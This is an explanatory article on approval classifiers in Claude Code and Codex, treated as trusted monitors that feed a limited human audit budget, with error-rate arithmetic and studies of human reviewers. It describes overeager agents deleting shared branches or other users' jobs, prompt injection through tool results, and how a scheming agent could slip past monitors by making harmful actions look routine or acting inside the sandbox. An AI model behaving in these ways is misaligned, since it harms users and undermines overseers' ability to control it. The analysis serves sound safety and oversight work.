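# Approval classifiers as trusted monitors with a limited human audit budget

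## What are approval classifiers, trusted monitors and audit budgets?

An approval classifier is a model that decides whether to allow or block an AI agent's action before it runs, in place of a person clicking "approve". Coding agents such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex work through tool calls. A language model outputs a request to run a shell command, edit a file or fetch a web page, the surrounding software carries it out, and the model uses the result to choose its next call. For a long time, the usual safeguard was to prompt the user to approve the riskier calls. OpenAI released Auto-review, a classifier for Codex, in April 2026. Anthropic's equivalent, auto mode, became the default for new Claude Code sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans in August, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

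Computer security has long used intrusion detection systems, which monitor network activity and raise alarms for a security officer to investigate. A monitor for AI agents could work the same way, sending alarms to a few human auditors who would find out whether an agent had done something it should not have. Approval classifiers already check many of the riskier calls, so they might be able to supply these alarms too. But their makers tuned them to interrupt users rarely, and a good alarm for auditors may need different tuning.

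### One request, three arrangements

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes an incident from the company's internal log. A user asked Claude Code to "clean up old branches". Branches are parallel lines of work in git, the standard system for tracking versions of code. Some exist only on the user's computer, and others are on a server shared with colleagues. The agent listed the branches on the server, built a pattern to pick out the old ones, and issued a command to delete them. No attacker was involved. This was an overeager action, meaning that the agent went beyond what the user had authorised while trying to complete its task.

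Consider first what happens with a human prompt. Claude Code stops, displays the command and waits for the user to accept or refuse it. The user knows better than anyone which branches "old branches" meant, and that is the great strength of asking. But the user also has to notice that the command reaches the shared server, and has to work out which branches the pattern matches, probably while thinking about something else. (Users approve 97% of these prompts, by Anthropic's count, though most of the commands are presumably harmless.)

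An approval classifier is a second model that receives the user's messages and the proposed command, and has to infer what the user wanted. Anthropic's classifier should block this deletion, because the request was vague, the action was irreversible, and the user may have meant only the branches on the local machine. A more exact request would change the verdict. In Anthropic's configuration guide, "clean up the repo" does not authorise a force-push, which overwrites history on the server, but "force-push this branch" does. After a block, the agent gets a reason and can look for a safer route, such as deleting only the local branches. The user sees a notification but doesn't have to respond. According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Code goes back to asking the user only after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session.

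The classifier can also mistakenly allow a risky action. *Auto mode for Claude Code*, Anthropic's launch announcement, gives two likely reasons: the user's intent is ambiguous, or the classifier lacks some fact about the environment. The command then runs and deletes the branches, and perhaps nobody finds out until a colleague looks for her work.

Now suppose that nothing intervenes while the agent is working. When the session ends, a monitor reads the whole record and gives it a suspicion score, say 70 out of 100. It also scores every other session that day, and a person audits the few with the highest scores. In an audit, a person examines one action or session that a monitor has flagged or that someone has picked at random. The auditor can read the request, the list of branches, the deletion and whatever the agent did next, and can ask the user what the request meant.

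By then the branches are gone, so the audit prevents nothing in this session, but it can establish whether the agent merely overreached or had a worse motive. It can also give the people in charge grounds to revoke a permission, write a new rule or stop using the model. The auditor has more evidence than the classifier had, because the auditor can see what came after a command that looked ordinary on its own. This arrangement already exists at Anthropic, where a safety pipeline flags some Claude Code sessions for review. It can also be combined with the others. One model could block calls as they come and save its verdicts for auditors to review.

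### Counting the errors

Any such detector can miss dangerous calls or flag harmless ones, and one example is enough to define all the usual measures of these mistakes. Suppose a classifier checks 1,000 tool calls, 10 of which are dangerous, and correctly labels 90% of the dangerous calls and 90% of the harmless ones.

| | Flagged | Let through | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous calls | 9 | 1 | 10 |
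| Harmless calls | 99 | 891 | 990 |
| All calls | 108 | 892 | 1,000 |

- The base rate is the share of all actions that are dangerous: 10 of 1,000, or 1%.
- Recall is the share of dangerous actions that the classifier flags: 9 of 10, or 90%.
- The miss rate, also called the false-negative rate, is the share of dangerous actions that it lets through. It equals one minus recall, so here it is 10%.
- The false-positive rate is the share of harmless actions that it flags: 99 of 990, or 10%.
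- Precision is the share of flagged actions that are in fact dangerous: 9 of 108, or about 8%.

The last figure tends to surprise people. A classifier that is right nine times in ten raises alarms that are wrong more than nine times in ten. (The same proportions appear in UT Austin's *Intrusion Detection*, a set of lecture slides, which puts the chance that an alarm is false at about 92%.) The reason is simply that harmless calls outnumber dangerous ones by 99 to 1, so a small slice of the harmless calls is still a bigger pile than nearly all of the dangerous ones. With *b* for the base rate, *r* for recall and *f* for the false-positive rate, Bayes' theorem gives

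precision = *b* × *r* / (*b* × *r* + (1 − *b*) × *f*).

When *b* is tiny, the second term in the denominator is much larger than the first unless *f* is tiny too. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 1999) works this out for a hypothetical computer installation with a million log records a day and two intrusions, each leaving traces in about ten records, which gives a base rate of 2 in 100,000. Even a detector that caught every intrusion would need a false-positive rate of about 1 in 100,000 for two thirds of its alarms to be real. At a false-positive rate of 1 in 1,000, its precision would drop to about 2%. Recall matters far less. Cutting it from 100% to 70% at the 1-in-100,000 rate lowers precision only from about 67% to 58%. Axelsson assumed these frequencies instead of measuring them, but the same arithmetic applies to anything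 rare.

Designers balance missed dangerous actions against false alarms mainly by setting the threshold, the suspicion score above which a monitor blocks an action or sends it to a human. Lowering the threshold catches more dangerous actions but also flags more harmless ones.

The figures that Anthropic published for auto mode show how steep the trade can be. The classifier answers yes or no, with no score, so the wording of its instructions does the work of a threshold. A quick first check, under an instruction to "err on the side of blocking", flagged 8.5% of harmless calls in ordinary company traffic and missed 6.6% of a set of real overeager actions. After a slower check had re-examined whatever the quick one flagged, the false-positive rate was 0.4% and the miss rate 17%. (The set held only 52 actions, so a true miss rate anywhere from roughly 10% to 30% would fit the result.)

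At those rates, in the example of 1,000 calls, the quick check alone would raise about 84 false alarms and catch 9 of the 10 dangerous calls. The full classifier would raise 4 false alarms and catch 8. It would miss one more dangerous call, but precision would rise from 10% to 68%. That precision depends on one call in a hundred being dangerous. If only one in 10,000 were, the full classifier's precision would be about 2%, and an auditor would read about fifty alarms to find one real case.

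### Trust, and the supply of auditors

The discussion so far assumes that the agent isn't trying to defeat the safeguard. Research on AI control asks whether the safeguard would still hold if the agent were trying, which doesn't require believing that any present agent is. Singapore AISI's *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026), a survey of research priorities in AI safety, lists among the open problems how to monitor untrusted, smarter systems with "a combination of humans and relatively trusted weaker systems".

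A trusted monitor is a model that checks another model's actions and is itself judged unlikely to be working against its overseers. "Trusted" describes the monitor's likely motives, not its skill. A weaker model is easier to trust because it is less able to carry out a hidden plan, but for the same reason it may fail to understand what a stronger agent has done. The trust is also provisional, since Singapore AISI counts the unverified alignment of AI overseers as a core research gap.

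Human auditors are scarce. Axelsson's installation had one security officer, who probably had other duties and could respond to only a few alarms. The audit budget is the number of audits that the available people can do properly in a given period. Suppose the team receiving the 108 flags in the table has time for 20 audits and picks them at random. On average, fewer than two of the 20 will concern a dangerous call, and the auditors will miss some of those. The reviewer detection rate is the probability that a human who examines a dangerous action recognises it as dangerous. If it were 80%, the 20 audits would catch, on average, 20 × 0.083 × 0.8, or about 1.3 of the original 10 dangerous calls.

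So a monitor with 90% recall can be the first step in a process that finds 13% of the danger. A score that ranked the worst cases highest would help a lot, because the team could spend its 20 audits where they are most likely to find danger. This is one reason to want a score from a monitor and not just a yes or no. Telling the auditors to hurry would probably not help. "Properly" is part of the definition because a rushed reviewer misses more. Axelsson also thought, but did not test, that an officer who received mostly false alarms would soon learn to ignore them all, even with time to investigate each one.

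### Accidents and opponents

A company that sells a coding agent has good reason to judge its classifier by how rarely it hinders users and how many accidents it prevents. Anthropic describes auto mode as a balance between users' desire not to be interrupted and the need to avoid harmful actions. In *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) report OpenAI's results for usability and safety. The usability result is the share of real requests that Auto-review approved (99.1%), and the safety results include the share of synthetic overeager actions that it refused (90.3%).

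They also give an illustrative count from use inside OpenAI. Of 10,000 actions, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox, a restricted environment that limits which files and networks an agent can reach. The other 720 needed permission to go outside it, and under the old arrangement each would have interrupted someone. Auto-review approved 713 and refused 7. After 4 of the refusals the agent found a safer way to continue, and after the other 3 it stopped and asked the user, so there were 3 interruptions instead of 720.

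Auditors would see the same numbers differently. For the user, a mistaken refusal usually means the agent has to retry once. If every refusal went to an auditor, each mistaken one would use up part of the audit budget. At the same rate, a company whose agents took a million actions a day would have 700 refusals a day to review. The 713 approvals matter even more to a security team, because any dangerous action among them would have raised no alert.

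How much the misses matter depends on where the danger comes from. Anthropic distinguishes four causes of dangerous actions:

- overeager behaviour, as with the git branches;
- honest mistakes, where the agent misjudges what a command will affect;
- prompt injection, meaning instructions hidden in content the agent reads, which turn it from the user's task;
- a misaligned model, which pursues a goal of its own.

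Anthropic tuned the classifier to the overeager actions and the honest mistakes because its internal testing had produced examples of both. It argues that the defence applies whatever the cause, since the remedy in all four cases is to block the action. This argument has some merit, because a classifier that recognises a deletion will stop it whether the agent was careless or malicious.

The miss rate does not carry over to deliberate attempts. In the table, the classifier misses one dangerous call in ten. That is a fair forecast for next week if the calls are accidents and resemble the ones in the test. An agent trying to delete the branches, however, would have some choice of method and every reason to pick the one that looked most like ordinary work. Its attempts would then cluster among the cases the classifier misses, and the one-in-ten figure would no longer be a good forecast. A security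 monitor has to handle such attempts, so its miss rate should be measured while someone is trying to get past it.

Trębacz and colleagues at OpenAI warn against treating Auto-review as protection against scheming, in which a model strategically hides its goals. A scheming model might make a request that looks benign or do its harm inside the sandbox, which Auto-review does not monitor. Anthropic's auto mode missed 7% of a set of synthetic attacks built to find the classifier's weak points, and Anthropic cautions against reading that figure as the miss rate on real traffic. Likewise, a miss rate measured on accidents is a poor guide to how many deliberate attempts would succeed.

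## How do the approval classifiers in Claude Code and Codex decide?

Claude Code and Codex each use a language model to decide whether to approve an agent's actions, but the two models review different actions and receive different evidence. Claude Code's classifier reviews most commands that could change something or reach the network, while Codex's mainly reviews requests to leave the sandbox. Anthropic described its classifier's design in a March 2026 engineering post and has since changed several parts of that design.

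### Which calls reach Claude Code's classifier

In one incident in that post, a user told Claude Code to "cancel my job", meaning a program running on a shared computing cluster. The agent queried the cluster, picked the job with the closest matching name, and tried to delete it. The job could have been somebody else's, so Anthropic intends auto mode to block a deletion like this.

Claude Code sorts every call into one of three tiers:

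- Safe tools, which can't change anything, run immediately. They include reading files, searching text and navigating code.
- Edits to files inside the project also run immediately, because the user can review them later through version control.
- Everything else goes to the classifier: shell commands, web requests, calls to outside services, file operations outside the project, and the launch of any subagent (a helper to which the agent hands part of its task).

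Deleting a cluster job takes a shell command, so the classifier checks it. The exemptions reduce delay and cost, since each check adds a call to another model and coding agents spend much of their time reading and editing files. But they also let a harmful edit inside the project usually run without any check.

Users can write rules that let certain commands run unchecked. Auto mode suspends the broadest rules, such as one that allows any Python command, because a Python program can do almost anything. Narrower rules, such as one for running the project's tests, stay in force. According to Anthropic's configuration guide, a narrow rule can still let a destructive argument through without review. Users can avoid this by sending every shell command to the classifier, but they then have to wait for each verdict.

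Anthropic has tightened the exemptions since March. Its product documentation page *Permission modes* lists protected files, such as git's internal records and Claude Code's own settings, and edits to these go to the classifier even inside the project. If a command in a terminal session would delete something as important as the user's home directory, Claude Code asks the user directly and refuses the command if the user doesn't answer within two minutes.

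### Block rules, exceptions and consent

The classifier is a general-purpose Claude model with a long prompt. It was Sonnet 4.6 in March and is now Sonnet 5 by default. The prompt tells it to judge a command by what it would do, even if the command looks harmless. If the agent writes a program to a file and then runs the file, the classifier has to evaluate the program. If the agent chains commands, the classifier has to treat them as one action.

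The classifier then goes through the block rules, the exceptions and the user's consent, in that order. Anthropic's March version had more than twenty block rules, which fell into four groups:

- destroying data or sending it outside, for example by overwriting history on a server or emptying cloud storage;
- weakening security, for example by disabling logs or changing the agent's own permissions;
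- crossing trust boundaries, for example by running code from an unfamiliar repository or hunting for usable credentials;
- skipping review or affecting other people, for example by deploying to production or modifying jobs that the agent didn't create.

The exceptions cover routine actions that match a block rule, such as installing a package the project already lists as a requirement. Anthropic keeps adjusting both lists. In March the classifier blocked pushes straight to a repository's main branch. The current rules allow such pushes in the repository in use, although the classifier still checks their contents. Other rules have become very specific. For example, the agent may not merge a pull request (a proposed set of code changes) that no human has approved, or disable a test that guards a security feature.

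Several rules depend on whether a destination is inside the organisation, and the classifier gets this information only from its configuration. By default it treats the project directory and the servers already linked to that directory as trusted. Help Net Security's *Anthropic trims action approval loop, lets Claude Code make the call* (2026) noted at launch that auto mode might therefore block ordinary pushes to a company's own repositories until an administrator listed them as trusted. Administrators write these entries in plain English because the classifier reads them as natural language. A company's false-positive rate must depend partly on how well someone has described its systems. Individual developers can also add exceptions, which can override the organisation's ordinary block rules.

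The classifier considers the user's consent last. It treats anything the agent chose on its own as unauthorised until the user says otherwise, and it treats "can we fix this?" as a question, not an instruction. Under the current rules, to clear a block the user has to name both the action and the detail that makes it dangerous. For example, "you can force-push" is not enough, but naming the branch as well would be. An approval normally covers one action. Users can also set limits in advance. After "don't push", the classifier blocks pushes that the rules would otherwise allow. But it rereads the conversation at every check to find that instruction, so the limit can be lost if Claude Code condenses a long conversation and drops the message.

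The classifier is designed never to approve a few actions, even when the user consents to them. Anthropic described these "hard denies" in August, and they mainly cover sending code or secrets to outside parties. A user who wants such an action has to leave auto mode or run the command by hand.

### A quick check and a slower one

The classifier can apply these instructions twice. The first check is quick and leans towards blocking, and it answers yes or no without reasoning first. If it would block the call, a slower second check uses the same prompt with a different final instruction and writes out its reasoning before deciding. Because the rest of the prompt is identical, the model can reuse most of the computation from the first check.

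The slower check never receives a call that the quick check allowed, so it can't catch anything the quick check missed. It can only reduce the number of blocks, either by clearing a false alarm or by releasing a dangerous call by mistake.

### What the classifier cannot see

In the March design, the classifier received the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Claude Code removed everything else, including the agent's prose and tool results.

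Anthropic removed the agent's prose from the classifier's input so that the agent couldn't persuade the classifier to make a bad decision. An agent trying to finish its task might well write that the user had "implicitly approved" a deletion, or that a job was definitely its own, and a classifier that read this might accept it as true. Anthropic removed the tool results because hostile instructions usually arrive through them. For example, a file might contain an instruction to send the project's passwords to a web address "for validation", and the agent might obey. The classifier wouldn't see the file, but it would have enough reason to block the command because it sends passwords to a stranger and the user didn't ask for that.

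When Anthropic included the agent's prose and the tool results, the classifier did worse on a test set of overeager actions, perhaps because a longer transcript is harder to read and contains more of the agent's framing. When Anthropic removed the user's messages as well as the prose and tool results, the classifier missed the fewest dangerous actions of any version but blocked things that users had plainly requested. Anthropic published no figures for these comparisons.

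The drawback is that the classifier often can't tell where something came from. If the user says "cancel my job" and the agent then deletes job abc123, the classifier can't tell whether the agent got abc123 from the cluster's list or made it up. It also can't look at the list to see whose job it was. A human asked to approve the same command could scroll up to check.

Claude Code now fills some of these gaps with facts it collects itself. Before a command that might discard unsaved work, it runs a git status check and gives the classifier the result. The classifier also reads CLAUDE.md, a file of project instructions that the agent loads at the start. This loosens the March rule a little, since the user may not have written that file.

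The classifier does not read tool results, so a separate detector scans them for prompt injection before the agent reads them. If a result looks suspicious, the detector adds a warning to it. To succeed, an injection has to get past that scan and then lead the agent to make a tool call that the classifier accepts as safe and in line with the user's request.

Subagents need extra checks because they take their instructions from the main agent. Those instructions take the place of the user's messages, so anything the main agent asked for would look authorised. Claude Code's classifier therefore checks the task when the main agent hands it over, while it can still compare the task with what the user said. It then checks each of the subagent's actions, and reviews the subagent's whole history before the results go back, in case something the subagent read had hijacked it. If that final review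 finds a problem, the main agent still receives the results, but with a warning.

Removing the agent's prose means the classifier's verdict doesn't depend on the agent explaining itself honestly. But if an agent wrote down a harmful plan and then carried it out through ordinary-looking commands, the classifier would have only the commands as evidence. Anthropic suggests combining the classifier with chain-of-thought monitoring, in which another model reads the agent's written reasoning.

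### What happens after a block

When a call is blocked, the agent receives the block as the call's result, with an instruction to find a safer way and not to work around the obstacle. In most sessions, the agent now gets only the name of the rule, such as "Data Exfiltration", instead of a written explanation. In the cluster job example, the agent could ask the user which job to cancel. The user can also open a list of recently blocked calls and let the agent retry one.

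Claude Code pauses auto mode and goes back to asking for approval after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session. Users can't change these limits. Approving an action turns auto mode back on, but the session count resets only after it reaches twenty and triggers a pause.

An unattended run has no user to ask, so Anthropic's March design ended the run when it reached a limit. The current version refuses the action and lets the agent continue. Its documentation attributes repeated blocks mostly to missing information about a company's systems, whereas the March post called the limits a backstop against a compromised or overeager agent that keeps pushing for the same outcome. Both explanations are plausible, and the number of blocks alone doesn't show which applies. An unattended run that has reached the limit looks like a good candidate for an audit.

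Much of the tooling for such an audit already exists, because Claude Code can pass the exact text of every blocked call to a script the company chooses. But auditors could have too many sessions to review. Anthropic reports that at Gusto, a payroll company, about 10% of Claude Code sessions since mid-May have included at least one block.

### Anthropic's error rates

Anthropic tested the March version on three sets of actions and reported the results for the quick check alone and for both checks together.

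| | Harmless calls blocked (10,000 real calls) | Overeager actions missed (52 real actions) | Data leaks missed (1,000 synthetic attempts) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quick check alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both checks | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The 10,000 calls came from Anthropic employees at work. The 52 overeager actions were ones that an employee refused during the session or somebody flagged afterwards. This set excludes dangerous actions that nobody noticed, so it probably underrepresents subtler ones. The synthetic leaks were attempts to send sensitive data out, many of them disguised.

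Based on the table, the slower check cleared about 95% of the quick check's false alarms, cutting them from 850 to 40 per 10,000 calls. It also released about 11% of the overeager actions and 4% of the leaks that the quick check had correctly flagged. That is a very good tradeoff for a user who would otherwise face 850 needless blocks. An auditor might still want to sample the flags that the slower check overturned, since some of them marked real dangers.

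In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier recognised the danger of an action, such as a force-push or a deletion, but accepted something in the conversation as permission. In one case, the user had said "clean up the PR" (pull request), which doesn't mention a force-push. In another kind of case, the user had approved a similar action earlier, and the classifier treated that one approval as a standing policy. It didn't check whether the apparent consent covered everything the action would affect. The classifier may have done better on data leaks because users seldom say anything that sounds like permission to send their passwords to a stranger. Anthropic tried rewording the instructions but found no change whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

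In the cases of misread consent, the classifier noticed the danger, but that information was lost when it reduced two judgements, "is this dangerous?" and "did the user ask for it?", to a single yes or no. If it had missed the danger, tuning its instructions wouldn't have helped much. A monitor that kept the judgements separate could send an auditor some of the dangerous actions that had seemed authorised. It would also send more false alarms, because people quite often ask for dangerous actions and mean it.

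All of these figures describe the March system. The model, the rules and the evidence have since changed, and the stricter wording about consent seems meant to prevent this particular error. Anthropic's August announcement reports other tests but no new result for the 52 overeager actions.

### Codex reviews requests to leave the sandbox

Codex relies first on containment. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, the usual settings let the agent read files, and make edits and run commands in the project directory, without network access. The operating system enforces these limits, whatever the model outputs. When the agent needs to do more, it asks for approval, by default from the user.

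Auto-review sends the request to another Codex agent instead. OpenAI's documentation page, *Auto-review*, calls this "a reviewer swap, not a permission grant", because the sandbox doesn't change. The reviewer decides on commands that need wider permissions, network requests that the sandbox blocks, edits outside the permitted directories, visits to new websites, and calls to outside tools that require approval. A command to cancel a job on a remote cluster would normally need network access, so it would go to the reviewer, while a command to delete a file in the project directory would not.

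Trębacz and colleagues argue for a separate reviewing agent because the main agent is under pressure to finish the task and may come to treat an approval boundary as an obstacle. The reviewer only has to decide whether the proposed action should run. In April, the reviewer was GPT-5.4 Thinking, set to a low level of reasoning. In OpenAI's tests, more powerful models were better at recognising both risk and the user's intentions. This makes it harder to choose a trusted monitor, because weaker models are easier to trust.

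Codex's reviewer sees much of what Anthropic removes from its classifier's input. It receives the user's messages, the agent's visible messages, the relevant tool calls and their results, and the action awaiting approval, but not the agent's hidden reasoning. It can also run read-only checks, though it rarely does. In the cluster example, the reviewer could see the list of jobs and notice that the closest match belonged to a colleague.

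The drawback is that the agent's excuses and any hostile text in the tool results can also reach the reviewer. In red-teaming, where testers try to defeat a safeguard, OpenAI found cases where Auto-review could be misled into approving commands. It's still unclear which design is better. Anthropic's comparison supports leaving the material out, but it tested Anthropic's model and prompt, and OpenAI's post describes no equivalent test.

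The reviewer sorts requests by risk. Low- and medium-risk actions can go ahead when the policy allows them. A high-risk action needs sufficient user authorisation and must not match a rule that forbids it. The reviewer refuses critical-risk actions. In the Codex app, a review can show the action's risk level and the reviewer's assessment of the user's authorisation alongside the verdict. This is close to the separation that would have preserved the warnings in Anthropic's misses. An auditor could ask for every high-risk action the reviewer approved.

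When the reviewer denies a request, the main agent gets the reasons and an instruction not to pursue the same outcome by a workaround. The agent has to find a materially safer alternative or stop and ask the user. Codex ends the agent's current turn after three denials in a row, or after ten among the last fifty reviews in that turn. The user can approve one retry of the exact action that was denied, but the reviewer checks the retry too and can refuse again if the policy doesn't let the user authorize that action. If the reviewer fails or times out, the action doesn't run.

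In OpenAI's illustrative count of 10,000 actions, about 93% stayed inside the sandbox and needed no review. The 720 requests to leave it led to only 3 interruptions, which is the basis for OpenAI's claim that Codex stops for approval roughly 200 times less often. A looser or tighter sandbox would change these numbers.

The formal evaluation has a usability part and a safety part. The 99.1% approval rate comes from requests in OpenAI's internal sessions that a user had already approved. So the reviewer refused 0.9% of the things people had accepted, which is a false-positive rate only if those people were right. On safety, Trębacz and colleagues report three results:

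- The reviewer denied 90.3% of synthetic overeager actions, which covered unintended data transfers, weakened security and irreversible operations.
- It denied 99.3% of synthetic prompt-injection cases in which the attack tried to run code remotely, steal secrets or upload data. Across all the attack categories, including deletion and tampering with data, the figure was 90.2%.
- On the hard version of a benchmark called MonitoringBench, it would have denied at least one action in 96.1% of the recorded runs.

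A footnote attributes the drop from 99.3% to 90.2% mostly to cases that the reviewer let through because it judged them not serious enough, and OpenAI's researchers often agreed. That may be fair, but it means that part of the miss rate depends on where someone draws the line for "serious". In the MonitoringBench figure, a run counts as a success if the reviewer refuses any action in it, even if the reviewer would have allowed other harmful actions in the same run. That makes sense for an alarm, which only has to bring a human to the session, but it can overstate how well the reviewer would work as a safeguard meant to stop each harmful action.

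### The two designs compared

| | Claude Code auto mode | Codex Auto-review |
|---|---|---|
| Runs without review | Safe tools, most edits inside the project, commands under narrow user rules | Whatever the sandbox already permits |
| Goes to the classifier | Most other commands, network requests, outside tools, subagent launches | Requests to leave the sandbox, outside tools that need approval, new websites |
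| Evidence | User's messages, most tool calls, project instructions, a few facts that Claude Code collects | User's messages, agent's visible messages, tool calls and results |
| Left out | Agent's prose, tool results | Agent's hidden reasoning |
| User's consent cannot clear | Hard denies, such as data leaks | Critical-risk actions |
| Limit on repeated blocks | 3 in a row or 20 in a session, then the user decides | 3 in a row or 10 of the last 50 reviews, then the turn ends |
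| If there is no verdict | The action doesn't run | The action doesn't run |
| Harmless actions blocked | 0.4% of real calls | 0.9% of requests that users had approved |
| Overeager actions missed | 17% of 52 real actions | 9.7% of synthetic actions |
| Other dangerous actions missed | 5.7% of synthetic data leaks | 0.7% of prompt injections in three categories, 9.8% in all categories |
| On by default | Yes, in most interactive sessions | No |

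We can't tell from the error rates which classifier is better. Anthropic measured its classifier on real overeager actions, while OpenAI used synthetic ones and gives no sample sizes. The rates for harmless actions also have different denominators. OpenAI measured refusals among requests to leave the sandbox, after the sandbox had handled most actions. Anthropic doesn't specify whether its 10,000 calls include the reads and edits that would never have reached the classifier.

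The consequences of a miss differ too. If Codex's reviewer never checks a harmful action because it happens inside the sandbox, the operating system still limits the damage. Claude Code users can also combine auto mode with a sandbox. *Running Codex safely at OpenAI* (OpenAI, 2026) describes settings that require OpenAI employees to keep Codex in a sandbox. The network policy it describes allows expected destinations and requires approval for unfamiliar ones. Codex can also export logs of users' prompts, approval decisions and tool results, which an auditor would need to reconstruct what the reviewer approved as well as what it refused.

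### From an option to the default

Auto mode launched in March 2026 on Team plans, where an administrator had to approve it first. Anthropic left it off by default in the desktop app. In the March post, Anthropic recommended it mainly to people who had been running Claude Code with no permission checks. Anthropic conceded that a 17% miss rate was arguably a step backwards for anyone who carefully reviewed every action.

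By August, Anthropic was comparing the classifier with typical user behavior, and it cited a study in which paid testers caught far fewer dangerous commands than auto mode did. On 14 August, auto mode became the default for new sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans (Hall, 2026, *PSA*). Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. But the default now also applies to careful reviewers who never change their settings. In March, Anthropic had called relying on auto mode a doubtful trade for careful reviewers.

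Enterprise customers and users of the cloud platforms initially had to opt in to auto mode. From version 2.1.283, interactive terminal and VS Code sessions start in auto mode by default on every plan and provider. Existing user settings still apply, and organisations with Anthropic's configuration for US health-privacy law start in manual mode. On 22 October, Anthropic announced that it would extend the default the following week to most Claude apps on the Pro, Max and Team plans. Current installations should be well past version 2.1.283, since Soldani (2026), in *Claude Code Complete User Handbook*, was already using version 2.1.322 on 12 November. The main exception is unattended runs, which now start in manual mode unless someone chooses otherwise. During these runs, Claude Code refuses any call that needs approval if there is no rule or program to approve it.

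Auto-review began as an option in Codex, and in OpenAI's documentation, approval requests go to the user unless someone turns it on. According to *Codex CLI v0.147.0* (2026), a blog post about that release, OpenAI added a command-line option on 7 August that turns Auto-review on for a session. This suggests that it was not yet the default. By the end of April, a week after Auto-review's release, sessions that used it already accounted for most of the text that OpenAI employees processed through the Codex desktop app.

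## How well do people catch dangerous actions when they review them?

When Anthropic made auto mode the default in August 2026, its main evidence was a study in which people caught 13.6% of dangerous commands and the classifier blocked 89%. Those people were clicking through permission prompts while working on something else, which is very different from auditing. But both tasks depend on how often a person who looks at a dangerous action recognises it, and that rate varies greatly with how rare dangerous actions are, how much the person can see, and how long they look.

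### One planted command per tester

Anthropic hired 1,053 paid testers through a research vendor for a coding study in a purpose-built test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text of the prompt changed, so nothing dangerous could run. Anthropic also tested auto mode on the same commands.

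The testers refused 143 commands and the classifier blocked 937. Anthropic also reports that the classifier blocked 800 commands the testers had approved, and the testers refused 6 that the classifier allowed. The other numbers in the table are calculated from these by subtraction.

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
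| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

If a company had used both safeguards and stopped any command that either one rejected, it would have stopped 943 commands, or 89.6%. The classifier alone would have stopped 89.0%, so the human click added about 0.6 percentage points.

The testers did worse on the classifier's mistakes, even though a person and a model notice different things. They caught 15% of the commands that the classifier blocked, but only 5% (6 of 116) of those it allowed. If the two had erred independently, the testers would have caught about 16 of the 116. Presumably some commands looked innocent to both. An audit scheme that samples from the actions a classifier allowed would have the same problem, because the dangerous actions among them are the ones that look most like ordinary work.

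The testers also got worse as their sessions went on. They refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session and about 5% of those that appeared after fifty or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. Fifty prompts is not many for a developer who works with an agent all day. (Some of the drop may come from differences between people, since a tester who clicks through everything may reach the fiftieth prompt more easily than one who stops to read. Anthropic doesn't say how it chose the moment for the swap.)

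The 13.6% figure is not a reliable estimate of the rate for developers at work. The testers had no stake in the code and could reasonably assume that little in a test environment mattered, which probably made them more careless than someone guarding their own files. Other features of the study made the task easier than it is in real life. The commands were clearly dangerous, whereas the deletion of "old branches" in Anthropic's incident log looked like routine cleanup. The testers also knew they were being evaluated, and each saw a dangerous command within a single session, which most developers presumably don't.

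Anthropic also does not report how many harmless prompts the testers refused. Someone who refused one prompt in seven at random would have scored about the same. In ordinary use people refuse only 3% of prompts, so the testers probably recognised some of the dangerous actions, although this compares two different groups of people.

Anthropic was also testing its own product. It presumably chose commands that fit its own idea of danger, which also underlies the classifier's rules. In Anthropic's March test on real overeager actions, the classifier missed 17%, compared with 11% here. But the gap between 14% and 89% is so wide that a moderate bias in the choice of commands wouldn't reverse it. The study can't show how an experienced engineer would do on a system she is responsible for.

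### Flagged sessions from real use

Anthropic also compared the two modes in sessions where people were working on their own code. Between May and June 2026, it took sessions that its safety pipeline had flagged for review, all from accounts that had agreed to let it use their data. A model then graded each session from 0 to 10 on how severe any harm was, and again from 0 to 10 on how explicitly the user had asked for the action. A severity of 7 meant damage to a production system, such as deleting rows from a live database, and 10 meant irreversible harm to a whole company.

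Under manual approval, 6.3% of flagged sessions contained a harmful action of severity 7 or above that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% in auto mode. Manual approval had the higher rate at every severity level Anthropic tested.

This comparison is more realistic than the tester study, but its groups are much less comparable because users chose their own mode. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) describes a cloud engineer at Gusto who switches out of auto mode when a session touches live infrastructure and checks each call by hand, as Anthropic advises for high-stakes changes. If many users do the same, manual sessions would include more of the work that could cause production-level harm, so they would look worse even if careful review was helping.

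The percentages also cover only flagged sessions. If the pipeline flagged many auto mode sessions for dangerous attempts that the classifier then blocked, those sessions would add to the total without containing any harm, which would lower auto mode's percentage. Anthropic doesn't report the number of sessions or how often the pipeline flagged sessions in each mode.

In a manual session, the user may have approved the harmful action at a prompt without having asked for it beforehand, so the result also depends partly on whether the grading model counted that approval as an explicit request. Anthropic reports no check of the model's grades against human ones. The session data are compatible with the tester study's conclusion, but they would be weak evidence for it on their own.

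### How people avoid the prompts

The 97% approval rate is weak evidence of carelessness by itself, since most commands are probably harmless. People's settings are stronger evidence, because a standing rule approves commands before anyone has seen them.

Anthropic found that by June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that let some shell commands run without a prompt. About 5% of users allowed every shell command, and another 43% allowed anything run through an interpreter such as Python, which is nearly as permissive. The share of users with such rules was growing by roughly 5 percentage points every five weeks. About 62% had either used the mode that bypasses permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" on a shell command, and a quarter of interactive sessions started in bypass mode.

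Trębacz and colleagues describe the same habits at OpenAI, where a sizable minority of users let Codex run every command beginning with "python" outside the sandbox. One user had given Codex standing permission to start further Codex sessions with the checks turned off. So under "manual approval", users often review only the actions that their own rules don't already allow. This also makes Anthropic's comparison of flagged sessions harder to interpret, since users may never have been asked to approve some of the harmful actions in manual sessions.

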